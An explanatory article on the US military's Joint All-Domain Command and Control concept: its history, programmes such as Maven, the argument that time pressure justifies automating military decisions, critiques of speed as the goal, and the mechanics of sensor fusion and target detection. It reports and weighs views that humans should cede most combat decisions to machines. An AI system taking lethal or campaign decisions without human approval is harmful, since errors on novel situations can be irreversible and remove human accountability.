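# Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) and the Automation of Military Decisions Under Time Pressure

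## What JADC2 is and what it is meant to change

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the US military's concept for connecting the sensors, commanders and weapons of all its services, so that a commander can draw on information from any of them and direct forces faster than an opponent can respond. The Pentagon set goals for the concept in 2019 and has called it CJADC2 since 2023. The added C stands for "Combined", the military term for working with allies. The concept is meant to change command and control, in which a commander exercises authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. For example, an admiral exercises command and control by posting two destroyers in a strait, learning from one that an unknown ship is approaching, and sending the other to follow it.

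### Command without JADC2

The Army, Navy, Air Force and other services recruit, train and equip forces, but they usually do not direct them in war. Eleven combatant commands do that. Each is a headquarters that directs forces from every service in one region or for one function. Central Command, for example, directs soldiers, ships and aircraft in the Middle East, while Transportation Command moves troops and supplies around the world. Seven of the 11 are regional, according to *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

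The work under a combatant commander is divided by domain. A domain is an area in which a military organises its operations: land, sea, air, space or cyberspace. A submarine belongs to the sea domain, but its missile may steer by a navigation satellite in the space domain. In *Joint All-Domain Command and Control*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, Hoehn (2022) wrote that land, air and maritime commanders each write their own plan from the combatant commander's broad intent. The planning takes large staffs with few computer tools, and where plans overlap, people often have to coordinate by telephone.

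It is also slow. Under joint doctrine, the planning cycle for air operations takes 72 to 96 hours. Controllers can divert an aircraft already in flight to a target that turns up in the meantime, but this means working around the plan. The services also built their own tactical networks, and the Army's could not exchange data with the Navy's or the Air Force's.

This most affects analysts in operations centres, the large rooms from which a commander follows and directs a campaign. Data reach them from several systems on several displays. They read from one screen, then turn and type the information into another, a routine that GAO calls the "swivel chair" approach. They have to do this because the systems hold data at different levels of secrecy and in different formats. But typing takes time, and software that might sort through the data cannot do so while each system keeps its own. Pentagon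 officials have argued that leaders in a future war may have to decide within hours, minutes or even seconds, which no staff working this way could manage.

### The parts of a decision

A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. It cannot be completed if any step fails. For example, a drone films a missile launcher, an analyst confirms what it is, an officer approves an attack, a jet drops a bomb, and the drone returns to check whether the bomb destroyed the launcher.

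The decision cycle is a broader idea. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described it as a repeated sequence of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which soldiers usually call the OODA loop. A fighter pilot sees an opponent bank left, works out what the opponent intends, chooses to climb, and climbs, then starts again. The opponent is going through the same sequence, and whoever finishes first changes the situation, leaving the slower side to act on outdated information. Military writers describe the faster side as acting "inside" the enemy's decision cycle.

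A course of action is a candidate plan for which forces do what, where and when. A general with orders to retake an island might weigh a night landing by helicopter against an assault from the sea after two days of bombardment. Once the general has chosen, much of the remaining work is battle management, the part of command and control that manages activities in the field under guidance already given. For example, a controller on a radar aircraft is doing battle management when they assign each fighter to an incoming bomber after someone else has decided to defend that airspace.

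People in the field describe how much a machine may do alone by saying whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, as when a rocket battery's computer works out the aim and then waits for an officer to approve firing. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it, as when a ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the system has started. An example is a munition that searches for radar signals and dives on the source of one it recognises, with no link back to its crew.

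### Sense, make sense, act

The Pentagon's full strategy for JADC2 is classified, but the Department of Defense has released an eight-page public version, the *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022). The summary organises the effort around three functions. "Sense" means discovering, collecting and combining data from all domains about friendly, enemy and neutral forces, and sharing the result. "Make sense" means analysing the data to understand what is happening and predict what the enemy will do. "Act" means deciding and getting the decision to the forces that must carry it out.

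Suppose a drone over a coastline photographs a truck that may be carrying an anti-ship missile. In the sensing step, software tags the image with its time, place, source and level of secrecy. Other services use the same tags, so without anyone retyping coordinates, the image appears beside a radio signal that a Navy ship picked up from the same spot and a satellite picture from an hour earlier.

To make sense of the report, software first compares the three pieces of evidence and suggests that the truck is a launcher, and an analyst checks this. The display also shows that a US destroyer is within the missile's range, that a friendly patrol is two kilometres from the truck, and that launchers of this type rarely stay parked for more than half an hour. It then lists what could be used against the truck: a jet 20 minutes away, an Army rocket battery already within range, and an electronic jammer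 that could blind the launcher's radar. Pentagon officials have compared this matching to the way Uber pairs riders with drivers.

The commander picks the rocket battery. The order and the coordinates go straight to the battery's computer, and the air commander receives the same data to keep aircraft out of the rockets' path. The drone then looks again, which starts another round of sensing. Under the older arrangement, the drone, the ship and the battery might have reported through three separate networks, and a target that stopped for half an hour could easily have left before the telephone calls were finished.

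Enemy jamming could cut any of these links, and the strategy assumed that it would. It therefore relied on mission command, the practice of giving subordinates an aim and letting them choose how to reach it. A battery commander who knows that the aim is to protect the fleet can fire on a launcher without asking if the radio is dead or there is no time to ask. But mission command works only if subordinates are used to deciding for themselves, and a network that shows a general every truck on a coast makes it easy for the general to decide about every truck. The Pentagon wanted both the network and mission command, and told commanders to train hard in conditions where sensors and communications barely work or fail completely.

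The summary also divides the work into five lines of effort:

1. The data enterprise covers common tags, interfaces and rules of access, so that one service's software can read another's data.
2. The human enterprise covers training, doctrine, organisation and the use of AI tools by commanders and staffs.
3. The technical enterprise covers secure communications that keep working under attack, and the software for planning and for coordinating strikes.
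4. Nuclear command and control gets a single sentence, which promises integration with JADC2 "where appropriate".
5. Mission partner information sharing covers the exchange of data with allies.

The passage that matters most for automation is in the part on the human enterprise. Officials wrote there that AI tools will create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities". This means a commander gives permission in advance, and it takes effect when a specified event occurs. For example, a commander might rule on Monday that any launcher that raises its missile within range of the fleet may be attacked. If a launcher does so on Thursday, nobody has to ask for permission. A person has still made the decision, but earlier, and about a class of targets rather than that particular launcher. If a machine recognises the event, it becomes hard to say whether the human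 is in the loop or on it. The US military has said it intends to keep humans involved throughout its decision-making, as Hoehn noted, but the public summary does not list the decisions a person must make at the time.

### From goals to a list of requirements

JADC2 grew out of a worry that most units lacked the data to identify and act quickly on large numbers of targets, and that each service kept building systems without regard to the others. The Pentagon outlined JADC2's goals in 2019. In January 2020 the deputy secretary of defense chartered a cross-functional team to coordinate the work. The team is a standing group of senior officers and officials from the services, the combatant commands and the Joint Staff. Lieutenant General Dennis Crall, the Joint Staff's head of command, control and communications, announced in June 2021 that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had approved the strategy.

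The public summary followed in March 2022. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s JADC2 strategy* called it "a bit of a damp squib" because it restated the ambition and gave little idea of how the services were carrying it out. The summary also didn't mention the seven basic products officers had spoken of, such as software tools and cloud storage for shared data. In January 2023, GAO's *Battle Management* reported that the Pentagon was still in the "early stages" of defining JADC2.

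The new name came that year. Margie Palmieri, then the Pentagon's deputy chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that officials wanted it to signal that "we operate and fight with our allies and partners all the time". Demarest (2023), in *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*, noted that the Army and the Air Force had already used the label in a two-year agreement in 2020.

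On 21 February 2024 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2 was "real and ready now". The phrase is a software industry term for the smallest version that people can put to use. The capability came out of the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series in which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office tries out new ways of combining data, about every 90 days. Hicks described the capability as fast and extremely reliable, but *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024) reported that she would not say where it was or what it was for. The announcement is therefore thin evidence about JADC2 as a whole, since it shows only that something worked in a setting that outsiders could not examine.

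In October 2024, the cross-functional team finished a more useful document, which states what systems under CJADC2 should be able to do. It lists 12 functions in four groups, reworded here more plainly from the version GAO published.

| Required capability | Functions |
|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation across domains, services, intelligence agencies and allies | 1. Take in, process and display data from the military and the intelligence agencies. 2. Estimate the people needed and available in an area of operations, and detect gaps. 3. Keep track of targets across domains and over time. |
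| Planning, including the choice of targets | 4. Bring the joint force's actions together for decision-makers. 5. Generate courses of action and select the best. 6. Fit plans together with those of higher headquarters and other commanders. |
| Direction of forces | 7. Distribute control, and manage authorities such as the rules on when forces may fire. 8. Pass mission-type orders to subordinates and partners, who carry them out in their own way. 9. Monitor whether forces are achieving their objectives. |
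| Operations with allies | 10. Share data with allies and partners. 11. Include allied forces in courses of action. 12. Inform and direct allied commands. |

Much of this is routine infrastructure. The fifth function is different because it covers selecting a plan as well as generating one, and the list describes what *systems* should do. A commander may well have to approve whatever plan the software selects, but the published wording also allows for much less human involvement.

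### A concept with no programme of its own

Most large Pentagon projects are programmes of record, meaning they have their own budget line and agreed targets for cost, schedule and performance. JADC2 has never been one. The Joint Staff told Hoehn that there would be no single programme or budget line for it, and the cross-functional team maintained in briefings between 2020 and 2024 that it was neither a single "box, platform, or system" nor a concept with one defined end state. *Connecting the battlefield*, a June 2026 Army account by Mills and Rosario, still called it a concept and a series of connected capabilities.

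There is no agreed figure for what JADC2 costs, and two estimates differ nearly fourfold because each relies on its own judgement of what counts as JADC2. Hoehn cited an analyst who searched the budget by keyword and found about $1.2 billion for fiscal 2022, a count that may have missed classified Navy projects. The data company Govini found roughly $22.5 billion since fiscal 2017, or about $4.5 billion a year, but included spending by other agencies such as NASA.

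The services are largely responsible for building JADC2. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System began as a replacement for a radar aircraft, became a plan for a digital network in 2019, and has since grown into the DAF Battle Network, which serves the Air Force and the Space Force, as officials explained on an Air & Space Forces Association panel (*DAF Battle Network*, 2026). The Army's Project Convergence, begun in 2020, is a series of large demonstrations and experiments in which soldiers try out new ways of linking sensors, AI and weapons. The Navy's Project Overmatch, also begun in 2020, aims to connect ships with one another and with Army and Air Force units.

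Combatant commands have also built their own tools. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Big IT Programs Need 'Course Correction,' General Says*, a general named Chung complained that "each theater is implementing its own flavor of CJADC2" because no common solution had arrived. GAO found in 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework for judging the combined progress of these efforts, and it lists its three recommendations from that review as open.

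The Pentagon is starting to budget for common software. It asked for more than $2 billion in fiscal 2027 to get beyond "fragmented deployments", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). Most of the money would pay for wider access to the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-built platform for fusing data and managing targets. Pentagon leaders decided in March 2026 to make Maven a programme of record. Every combatant command already uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), but it is hard to tell from outside how far it has connected the commands. When reporters asked in the summer of 2026, a Pentagon official did not directly clarify how integrated they were, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven smart system program director* (2026).

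### "Every sensor to every shooter"

The Pentagon initially promoted JADC2 with the slogan of connecting every sensor to every shooter (anything that can attack a target). By 2025, a senior Air Force official was telling GAO that people now largely viewed the idea as unrealistic and unhelpful.

A thousand sensors and a thousand weapons make a million possible pairs, almost none of which would ever be useful. A sonar in the Atlantic is no use to an artillery battery in Korea. A shared network removes the need for a million separate links, since each sensor and each weapon needs only one connection. The harder problem is that somebody or something must still decide which data go to whom, over radios that use different frequencies and standards, and through satellite links that add delay and cope badly with jamming. In a 2023 interview with Breaking Defense, an advocate of JADC2 dismissed the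 slogan of connecting every sensor to every weapon as something for PowerPoint presentations. On this view, commanders need to connect "the right sensor to the right weapon at the right time".

Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, had reached a similar position out of concern about cost. He warned that complex command and control projects had a history of promising too much and delivering too little, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operationally Focused ABMS*. He told Janes (2022) that some of the work so far had been good, but "it's not integrated and focused enough in my mind". He wanted to fund specific links with a measurable military benefit.

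Bryan Tipton, the chief architect of the DAF Battle Network, told an AFA panel that with CJADC2 as the goal, "I have a real challenge figuring out what good is". His team instead imagines a hard future battle and breaks it into "mission threads", sequences of steps that lead to one outcome. A thread might be a kill chain from a particular satellite to a particular weapon, or the delivery of a plan to the units that need it. Engineers can test a thread by checking, for example, that planning, intelligence and targeting data will reach a new fighter by the year it enters service.

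The slogan has faded from official writing, but the ambition remains. Mills and Rosario wrote of connecting "all U.S. military assets across every domain". The emphasis has changed more, shifting toward the commander, whom the phrase "sensor to shooter" leaves out. The cross-functional team came to insist that CJADC2 is not primarily about sensors and shooters, and in its briefings it talked instead about the art and science of decision-making. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg went further, calling for "AI-enabled decision-making as the cornerstone of our strategy" in a memorandum quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). He also ordered a study of whether CJADC2 should be put under a single manager.

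## Why commanders are expected to have less time

The case for automating command is largely that commanders are expected to have less time between learning of a threat or target and having to act on it. This time compression comes from faster weapons, targets that move or hide, threats that arrive in large numbers, and cyber and electronic attack. When the Pentagon released its JADC2 strategy in March 2022, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that it was "about dramatically increasing the speed of information sharing and decision making", C4ISRNET reported.

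### Four sources of time compression

A faster weapon gives less warning. If a missile flies straight at a ship at speed v and the crew first detects it at distance R, they have a time of R/v before it hits. The curve of the Earth hides a missile that flies low over the sea, so a radar 25 metres above the water first detects a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 30 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile would hit 100 seconds later, and at 1,000 metres per second it would hit in 30 seconds.

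The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the radar needs 10 seconds to confirm and track the missile, and the ship has to hit it at least 6 kilometres out with an interceptor that takes another 10 seconds to get there. The slower missile reaches that point in 80 seconds, which leaves 60 seconds for the decision. The faster one reaches it in 24 seconds, which leaves 4. The second missile is about three times as fast, but the crew has a fifteenth of the time to decide, because the radar and the interceptor take as long as before.

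Detecting the missile earlier is an alternative to deciding faster. If an aircraft spots the faster missile 150 kilometres away and passes the track to the ship, the crew has about two minutes to decide instead of four seconds. JADC2's shared sensors can therefore reduce the pressure to automate, which advocates of faster decisions seldom mention.

When the target moves, the attacker runs out of time. A launcher that drives away at 40 kilometres an hour can be almost 7 kilometres away after 10 minutes. If it could have gone in any direction, the search area is about 140 square kilometres. After 20 minutes it is about 560 square kilometres, because the area grows with the square of the delay. Roads and hills narrow the search in practice, but a short delay still makes the launcher much harder to find.

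Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, wrote that forces within range of an opponent's long-range weapons now have to disperse, gather as briefly as possible to strike, and disperse again. Price's examples of the danger include the Ukrainian rocket strike on a Russian barracks at Makiivka. If soldiers learn from such strikes, their enemies will have fewer targets that stay still for an hour.

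A large number of threats can overload a defender even when each one is slow. In June 2017 a Chinese state-owned company, China Electronics Technology Group, flew a test swarm of 119 drones, a record at the time, according to Al Majalla's *Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Power*. If 119 drones approached a base at 30 metres per second from 10 kilometres away, they would arrive in about five and a half minutes. An operator who needed 10 seconds to check each drone and assign a weapon to it would get through 33 in that time. Four operators could just handle all 119 if they never picked the same drone twice.

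Armies usually manage large numbers of soldiers through hierarchy. A platoon has three or four squads and a company has three to five platoons, because one person cannot directly manage a hundred subordinates. *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from Scharre's 2023 book on AI and military power, argues that this limit does not apply to AI systems, which could coordinate hundreds or thousands of separately moving units. But most of the drone groups seen in combat up to then consisted of many drones that did not coordinate with one another.

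Electronic attack can leave even less time. A radio can avoid jamming by changing frequency, for example 100 times a second. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a light, and the radio uses 25 frequencies in that time, so nobody could choose them by hand. Hoehn reported that some analysts argue jamming will demand split-second decisions about when forces can send short bursts of communication, and noted that cyber operations could also outpace human decision-making. People can still decide in advance which messages should go first.

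### The argument from competition

A commander facing short deadlines might still choose not to automate, accepting some losses to keep people in charge. According to the competitive argument, however, an opponent may not make the same choice. Suppose two armies each need an hour to find and strike a target, and one cuts this to half an hour. It can now hit the other's launchers before they move. Once the other army catches up, neither has an advantage, but both have half as long to decide. If human approval takes five of the remaining 30 minutes, it is an obvious step to cut next.

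The choice to automate military decisions can be seen as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by automating, regardless of what the other does, but both may end up worse off than if neither had automated. This argument holds only if acting first brings a real advantage and waiting for human approval is what delays the slower side.

The argument usually starts with John Boyd, who developed his idea of the decision cycle from air combat. As an instructor, he had a standing $40 bet that he could get behind any challenger within 40 seconds, and he never lost it, according to Grant Hammond's introduction to Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). In a 1987 briefing on command and control, Boyd extended the idea to whole organisations. On a slide that Price quotes, he advised operating inside the adversary's loops to create "uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear,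 panic, chaos".

Price reads that list as a spiral in which each condition can lead to the next. A headquarters that doubts its reports takes longer to check them, so its orders arrive late and its units stop trusting them. A small lead in speed could matter a lot because it could grow in this way. But the theory is conditional. Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) summarised it in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled Command and Control* as holding that the side that completes the loop faster wins if all else is equal.

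John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, took the argument about speed much further in *On Hyperwar*, a 2017 article in the US Naval Institute's magazine. They defined hyperwar as a type of conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the loop, as quoted by the American Security Project. In a later book, they explained that the word had been used in the Second World War to mean fighting in many theatres at once. They kept the idea of many simultaneous actions and added machines that plan, execute and adapt, making thousands of individual decisions after people have given broad instructions.

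In the C4ISRNET interview *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain said that AI would "shrink the OODA cycle to nothingness" and make it almost impossible to keep humans in the loop in most places. He said that too much human control would leave a force at the mercy of faster enemies, but that too little, too soon, would put transparency and safety at risk. He also said that starting a war would remain a human choice. Husain's company sold AI, so he had a commercial interest in the idea. By 2021 he and Allen were calling for "safer, more explainable AI systems", in the summary of a talk published as *AI Will Change War*.

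A similar idea had already appeared in China. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study of Chinese military writing on AI, reported that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which the human mind can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. In her notes, Kania traces the idea to an article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College, which China Military Online published in March 2016, more than a year before *On Hyperwar*. In Scharre's translation, Chen wrote that the human brain "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines".

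One article by an officer at a military college is not Chinese policy, and Kania found no formal Chinese military strategy for AI at the time. She also described a milder arrangement than Chen's sentence suggests, in which humans would stay "on the loop" as planners and commanders with final authority while machines did most of the fighting. Scharre thought a battlefield singularity was unlikely in the near or medium term. AI has improved quickly since then, so that forecast may be out of date, though armed forces also need years to buy equipment and reorganise.

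The competitive argument is still current. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, held that the tempo across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum already exceeds what people can follow without help. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but that as long as a human makes the decision, "the cycle runs at human speed". It also claims that America's adversaries are moving toward machine speed faster than America is. Kania had found Chinese officers worrying that they might fall a generation behind the United States. Each side can cite the other as a reason to hurry, whether or not the other is ahead.

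### Is the decision the slow step?

Faster decisions help only to the extent that decision-making was causing the delay. In a US military experiment, staff took about 16 minutes to produce battle plans, and software took about 8 seconds. Suppose that planning is one step in a 60-minute kill chain, with invented but plausible times for the other steps.

| Step | With staff planning | With software planning |
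|---|---|---|
| Find and identify the target | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Plan the strike | 16 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Approve it | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Move the weapon to the target | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Assess the result | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total | 60 minutes | about 44 minutes |

Planning has become 120 times as fast, but the whole chain is only 1.36 times as fast. This follows from Amdahl's law in computer engineering, which says that if a step takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Planning took 16 of the chain's 60 minutes, so p is 16/60, and s is 120. Even if planning took no time, the chain would still take 44 minutes.

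Fast planning matters more when many targets are waiting. A staff that makes one plan at a time, at 16 minutes each, can plan fewer than four strikes an hour. Software that takes 8 seconds per plan could plan 450. But if the force has 10 aircraft and each needs two hours to fly out, return and rearm, it can carry out only five strikes an hour. The number of aircraft then limits the rate, so planning 120 times faster adds only one or two strikes an hour, though that may still be a useful gain.

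A warship steaming at 30 knots needs about 18 hours to cover 1,000 kilometres, however quickly its orders arrive. Software can often help by choosing a unit that is already close, but if there is none, the commander has to wait. Software can also find the nearest depot that holds the right missile, but it cannot restock depots that have run out.

Political approval is different because the delay may be deliberate. A president might hold back a strike for a day to consult allies or to see whether the other side withdraws. Software could deliver the request and the evidence sooner, but the president would still want that day to consult or wait. Annett noted that AI which speeds up commitment can "compress opportunities for political intervention". This is a disadvantage for a government trying to keep a crisis under control.

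The simple OODA loop makes such delays easy to forget. Simpson and colleagues report criticism that it leaves out planning, system delays and the conditions for stopping, and so makes speed look like the aim. Brehmer proposed a Dynamic OODA Loop that includes the delays. A staff that mapped its own delays this way might find that more trucks would be the best investment.

### Objections to speed as the goal

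Boyd gave orientation at least as much weight as speed. In his fuller diagram of the loop, a person makes sense of new information through culture, past experience and analysis, and an error at that stage spoils the decision and action that follow. If a staff mistakes a column of decoys for the enemy's main force, it will send its reserves to the wrong place, and faster software will only make that happen sooner. According to the Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023), a decision in Boyd's loop is like a scientific hypothesis, and an action is its test. If the understanding behind them is flawed, rapid processing "may simply hasten an inappropriate decision or action".

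Going faster can also make a force predictable. According to a passage quoted in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015), what counts is "the relative tempo or a variety in rhythm", because changes of speed keep the opponent from recognising a pattern. US planning doctrine also allows for slowing down, as Price pointed out. Insurgents often hold the initiative while moving far more slowly than the army they are fighting.

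One reply is that software can also help with orientation, by comparing reports and exposing contradictions that a tired analyst would miss. A staff can also use the time it saves to think. If software drafts a plan in seconds and the enemy will not move for an hour, the commander has most of an hour to question the plan. This reply has merit, but if the competitive argument is right, the staff will soon have to give up that hour.

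Boyd's own work does not easily settle the matter, because he left mostly slides, and Hammond had seen 19 versions of the main briefing. *The Weakness of OODA* (Cavanaugh, 2021) criticizes followers who say that Boyd is misunderstood, and calls the loop "tactically useful, but strategically limited". The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* reports that other scholars have also doubted that lessons from air combat apply to whole wars, but it rejects the harsher charge that Boyd's influence led to the disasters in Iraq and Afghanistan.

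The criticism about scale is better founded. A pilot sees within seconds whether a turn worked, but a general who cuts a supply road may wait two weeks to learn whether the enemy is short of fuel. If the general decides again every hour in the meantime, each new decision rests on much the same evidence as the last, so going round the loop faster teaches the general very little.

Long wars raise another difficulty. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022 and has lasted years, with factories, money and recruits mattering as well as tempo. In 2023, Price already saw economics as crucial to stamina and resilience there. *Speed Not Scale Will Decide the Next War* (RealClearWorld, 2026) argues the opposite, treating the belief in mass and endurance as a legacy of the two world wars. A fast enough force might win before endurance matters.

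Firing faster uses up supplies sooner. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles, makes five more a day and fires 25 a day. Its stock lasts 50 days. If a faster kill chain lets it fire 105 a day, the stock lasts 10. The speed is worth it if the enemy gives up within those 10 days. Otherwise, the country can then fire only the five missiles it makes each day. Nobody can be sure beforehand which will happen.

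Simpson and colleagues make the most developed case against tuning a force for speed, warning of a "fragility trap". Automating simple functions makes command more responsive, which encourages a military to automate harder ones. Eventually the software is making decisions that depend on context and judgement, and an event occurs that is unlike anything in its training. For example, if an enemy opened a war by having fishing boats cut undersea cables, software trained on wars that open with missile launches could classify the boats as ordinary fishing traffic and keep making quick, confident decisions on that basis.

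The paper discusses whether a military should automate lethal decisions when an AI system's confidence is 99%, if the other 1% could bring irreversible consequences. Over 100 independent decisions with a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The real risk could be higher, since a system's confidence is least reliable in situations it has not encountered before. Frequent retraining may not fix this, because the system may keep updating an inaccurate model of the situation. Simulated wars can supply more training data, but they reflect their designers' assumptions about how the enemy will fight.

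Simpson and colleagues want command systems to be "antifragile", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for things that improve from shocks. Such a system needs spare capacity and a record of what went wrong, and its operators deliberately cause small failures to find its weak points. For example, a headquarters might cut its own network without warning once a month, then fix whatever broke.

The paper's argument is conceptual, and its main example of machines failing quickly comes from stock markets, where automated trading has caused crashes too fast for people to stop. Slow command can also be fragile. A headquarters that needs 20 minutes to approve a response cannot act in time against missiles that land in two. The paper accepts that doing nothing against a volley of hypersonic missiles could be so damaging that full AI control is worth the risk of error, but says a decision to launch a hypersonic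 attack needs context more than speed. It also accepts that designers can optimise for several aims at once, so a fast system does not have to sacrifice everything else.

### Which decisions the time argument covers

A rough rule can express the contrast between defending against missiles and launching them. Let q be the chance that waiting for a person's approval makes the response too late, and L the loss if it does. Let m be the chance that the person would have stopped a harmful mistake, and E the damage from that mistake. Removing the approval reduces the expected loss only if qL is greater than mE. Time compression raises q but does not change m or E.

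Jamming is the clearest case for automation. Nobody can approve frequency changes 100 times a second, so q is close to 1, and a bad choice usually only garbles or delays a message. Missile defence is also a strong case, because a crew with four seconds to decide will probably be too late, and L is the loss of the ship. A mistake usually wastes an interceptor, but if the radar track is an airliner, E is enormous. The argument therefore supports automatic fire only in places and conditions where such a mistake is very unlikely. If the crew has two minutes' warning of an approaching aircraft, the case for removing them from the decision is much weaker.

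A strike on a mobile launcher falls in between. If the launcher will leave in three minutes and a rocket can reach it in two, a two-minute check before firing gives the launcher time to leave. If the weapon is a jet 20 minutes away, someone can do the same check while the jet is flying, so it adds no time.

The argument from time pressure is weakest for campaign decisions. A commander deciding whether to open a second front, or which city to defend through the winter, usually has days or weeks. A wrong choice can kill thousands of people, and it may be impossible to undo. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) also claims that AI cannot reliably replace human judgement in strategic decisions, and that growing reliance on it makes human involvement more important. AI has advanced a great deal since 2022, and the claim about its ability may not last. But even if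 AI were excellent, a commander with a week to decide would gain little from an answer in 8 seconds, so anyone who wants to hand such decisions to software has to show that it would make better ones.

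## Joining sensor data from separate services

A commander with a week to decide and a ship's crew with four seconds both need to know where things are, and command systems show them this as tracks. A track is a continuing record of one object's position, movement and likely identity. A shared track is one that units from several services can see and act on. Producing a shared track takes six steps (collection, detection, formatting, transmission, fusion and display), and a mistake at any step can end up on the commander's map.

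### From a detection to a shared track

In the earlier example, a drone photographs a truck that may carry an anti-ship missile, and a Navy ship picks up the truck's radio signal. Cloud can hide the truck from the drone, and if the crew keeps the radio off, the ship has no signal to collect. Both sensors also record the time. If the truck is moving at 15 metres per second and the drone's clock is off by 10 seconds, the recorded position is wrong by 150 metres.

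Detection software then draws a box around each object it finds in the pictures and adds a label and a confidence score, such as "missile launcher, 0.8". It may miss a truck under a net or label a fuel tanker as a launcher.

The detection then has to go into a format that other systems can read. *System of System Integration Technology and Experimentation (SoSITE)* (Shaw, 2016), a briefing for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, described three organisations that record the same location differently. One uses latitude and longitude, another uses distances from the centre of the Earth, and the third uses a military map grid. Small errors in converting between these formats can have large effects, such as moving a ship from the coast near Dubai to Lithuania if latitude and longitude are swapped.

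A radio or satellite link carries the message to other units. Hills or jamming may block it, and a busy network may hold it in a queue. If it arrives 20 seconds late, the truck has moved 300 metres.

Fusion software has to work out whether the drone and the ship have found the same truck. Suppose the drone's estimates of position along the road have a typical error (standard deviation) of 30 metres, and the ship's 40 metres. If they have found the same truck, their estimates should typically differ by √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres. A gap of 50 metres therefore fits a single truck, while a gap of 300 metres almost certainly means two trucks or a faulty sensor.

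If the software matches both reports to one truck, it averages the two position estimates, weighting each by 1/σ², where σ is the sensor's typical error. The drone's estimate gets 64% of the weight and the ship's gets 36%. If the drone puts the truck 100 metres past a bridge and the ship puts it 150 metres past, the combined estimate is 118 metres. The typical error of the combined estimate is 1/√(1/30² + 1/40²) = 24 metres, which is smaller than either sensor's error.

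A wrong match cancels this gain. If the two reports describe different trucks 50 metres apart, the map will show one truck at a spot where there is none. The software can also count the same report twice. Suppose the drone's detection reaches a headquarters directly and again through an Army unit. If the software treats the copy as new evidence, the calculated error falls from 30 metres to 21, although the copy adds no information. Tags that record the origin of each report prevent this, but only if every system along the way keeps them.

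The track finally appears as a symbol on a map. Unless the designers show the age of the last report, the symbol looks the same whether that report came two seconds or 20 minutes ago. Having many data sources makes such problems more likely. Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 sources in 2024 and has added many since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

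### How accurate the detections are

Project Maven, the Pentagon AI effort that led to the Maven Smart System, first tried its algorithms on drone footage from Somalia in 2017. Special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help, and during one live raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed. But its detections were still wrong more than half the time, according to Lawfare, which drew on an account by journalist Katrina Manson.

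In 2024, Manson reported for Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Those figures are out of date because image recognition has improved a great deal since then, and only new tests on the same pictures could show how people and software compare today.

A single percentage also doesn't distinguish missed launchers from harmless trucks flagged by mistake. If 20 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, a detector that finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles classifies about 99% of all the vehicles correctly. But it flags 18 launchers and about 100 harmless vehicles, so only about 15% of its alarms are real. If its operators require a higher confidence score, it might find 12 launchers and raise only 10 false alarms, but it would miss eight launchers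 instead of two.

Fusion can reduce false alarms. Suppose a ship's receiver picks up a launcher's typical radio signal from half of the launchers and from 1% of other vehicles. If analysts look only at vehicles flagged by both the original detector and the receiver, they are left with about nine launchers and one false alarm, but they miss the other 11 of the 20 launchers. The calculation assumes that the two sensors make mistakes independently, whereas a decoy with a fake transmitter would fool both.

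### Gateways, a universal radio and common standards

The services cannot combine their sensor data if, for example, a ship's computer cannot read a drone's message. Most US defence systems use "about a dozen different software languages", Ron Fehlen, a Lockheed Martin vice president, said in an article carried by The Watch (2026). The systems also use different radios.

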